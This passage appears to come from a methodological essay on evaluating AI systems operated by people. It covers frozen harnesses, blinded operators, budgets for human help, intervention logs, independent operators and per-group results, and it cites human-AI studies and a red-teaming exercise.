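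2. A frozen harness. If designers can repair the harness after each failure, the model gets credit for their repairs. Han and colleagues therefore list the exact version of each harness they used. The cost is that a trivial fault, once frozen in, counts against the model for the whole test. The choice of harness can also decide the result. In Claude Code, Gemini 4 Argon beat Claude Opus 5 by 43.2% to 40.8%, while in OpenHands it lost by 31.1% to 41.9%. Freezing two or three harnesses makes this visible.

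3. Operators who don't know the answers. Pfungst's experiments show what this prevents, which is crediting the system with knowledge that came from the person beside it. The evaluator has to find people who are competent but uninformed, and keep everyone who knows the answers away from them. Blinding fails when a capable operator works out the answer during the test. A group of similar people doing the same tasks without the model shows how often that could happen.

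4. A budget for human help. Without one, a success that took a week of steering can look the same as one that took a single request. Jahani and colleagues gave people 25 minutes and based their main analysis on each person's first ten prompts. A budget cuts off some successes that a more patient operator would have had. It also lets through short, decisive hints like "look at the colours". An evaluator can test several budgets, such as no messages, one and ten, and forbid hints about method in some of them.

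5. A log of every intervention. This prevents the claim that a system worked alone when someone had reworded the request five times and discarded nineteen outputs. Logging costs little, but reading the logs takes time, and operators may object to it or behave differently. A log also misses advice given in the corridor, and it doesn't show which messages mattered. Replaying the run without a message can show that. Jahani and colleagues could replay prompts easily because their image models remembered nothing between attempts. In a long conversation, each message responds to the previous output, so a replay may soon stop making sense.

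6. Independent operators. With only one operator, M and MO are impossible to separate, and a talented user looks like a talented system. Outsiders need pay, access and training. Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues (2025), in *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*, repeat a common criticism of companies' own red teams, that they are too uniform and not blind enough. The ARIA red-teaming exercise they describe was open to any adult living in the United States and enrolled 457 people. But volunteers aren't a random sample, and for a later exercise the organisers chose from the 30 highest scorers. Outsiders also add less than their number suggests if they all follow the same prompting guide.

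7. Results by operator group. Suppose 80% of users are experienced and succeed 90% of the time, while the rest are new and succeed 20% of the time. The average, 76%, describes neither group. Separate results need many more people. Measuring a success rate near 50% to within 10 points takes about 96 people if each does one task, so four groups need nearly 400. An evaluator who chooses the groups after seeing the results can nearly always find one that did well, so the groups should be public before testing starts. ARIA's 19 ordinary users were too few to divide at all.
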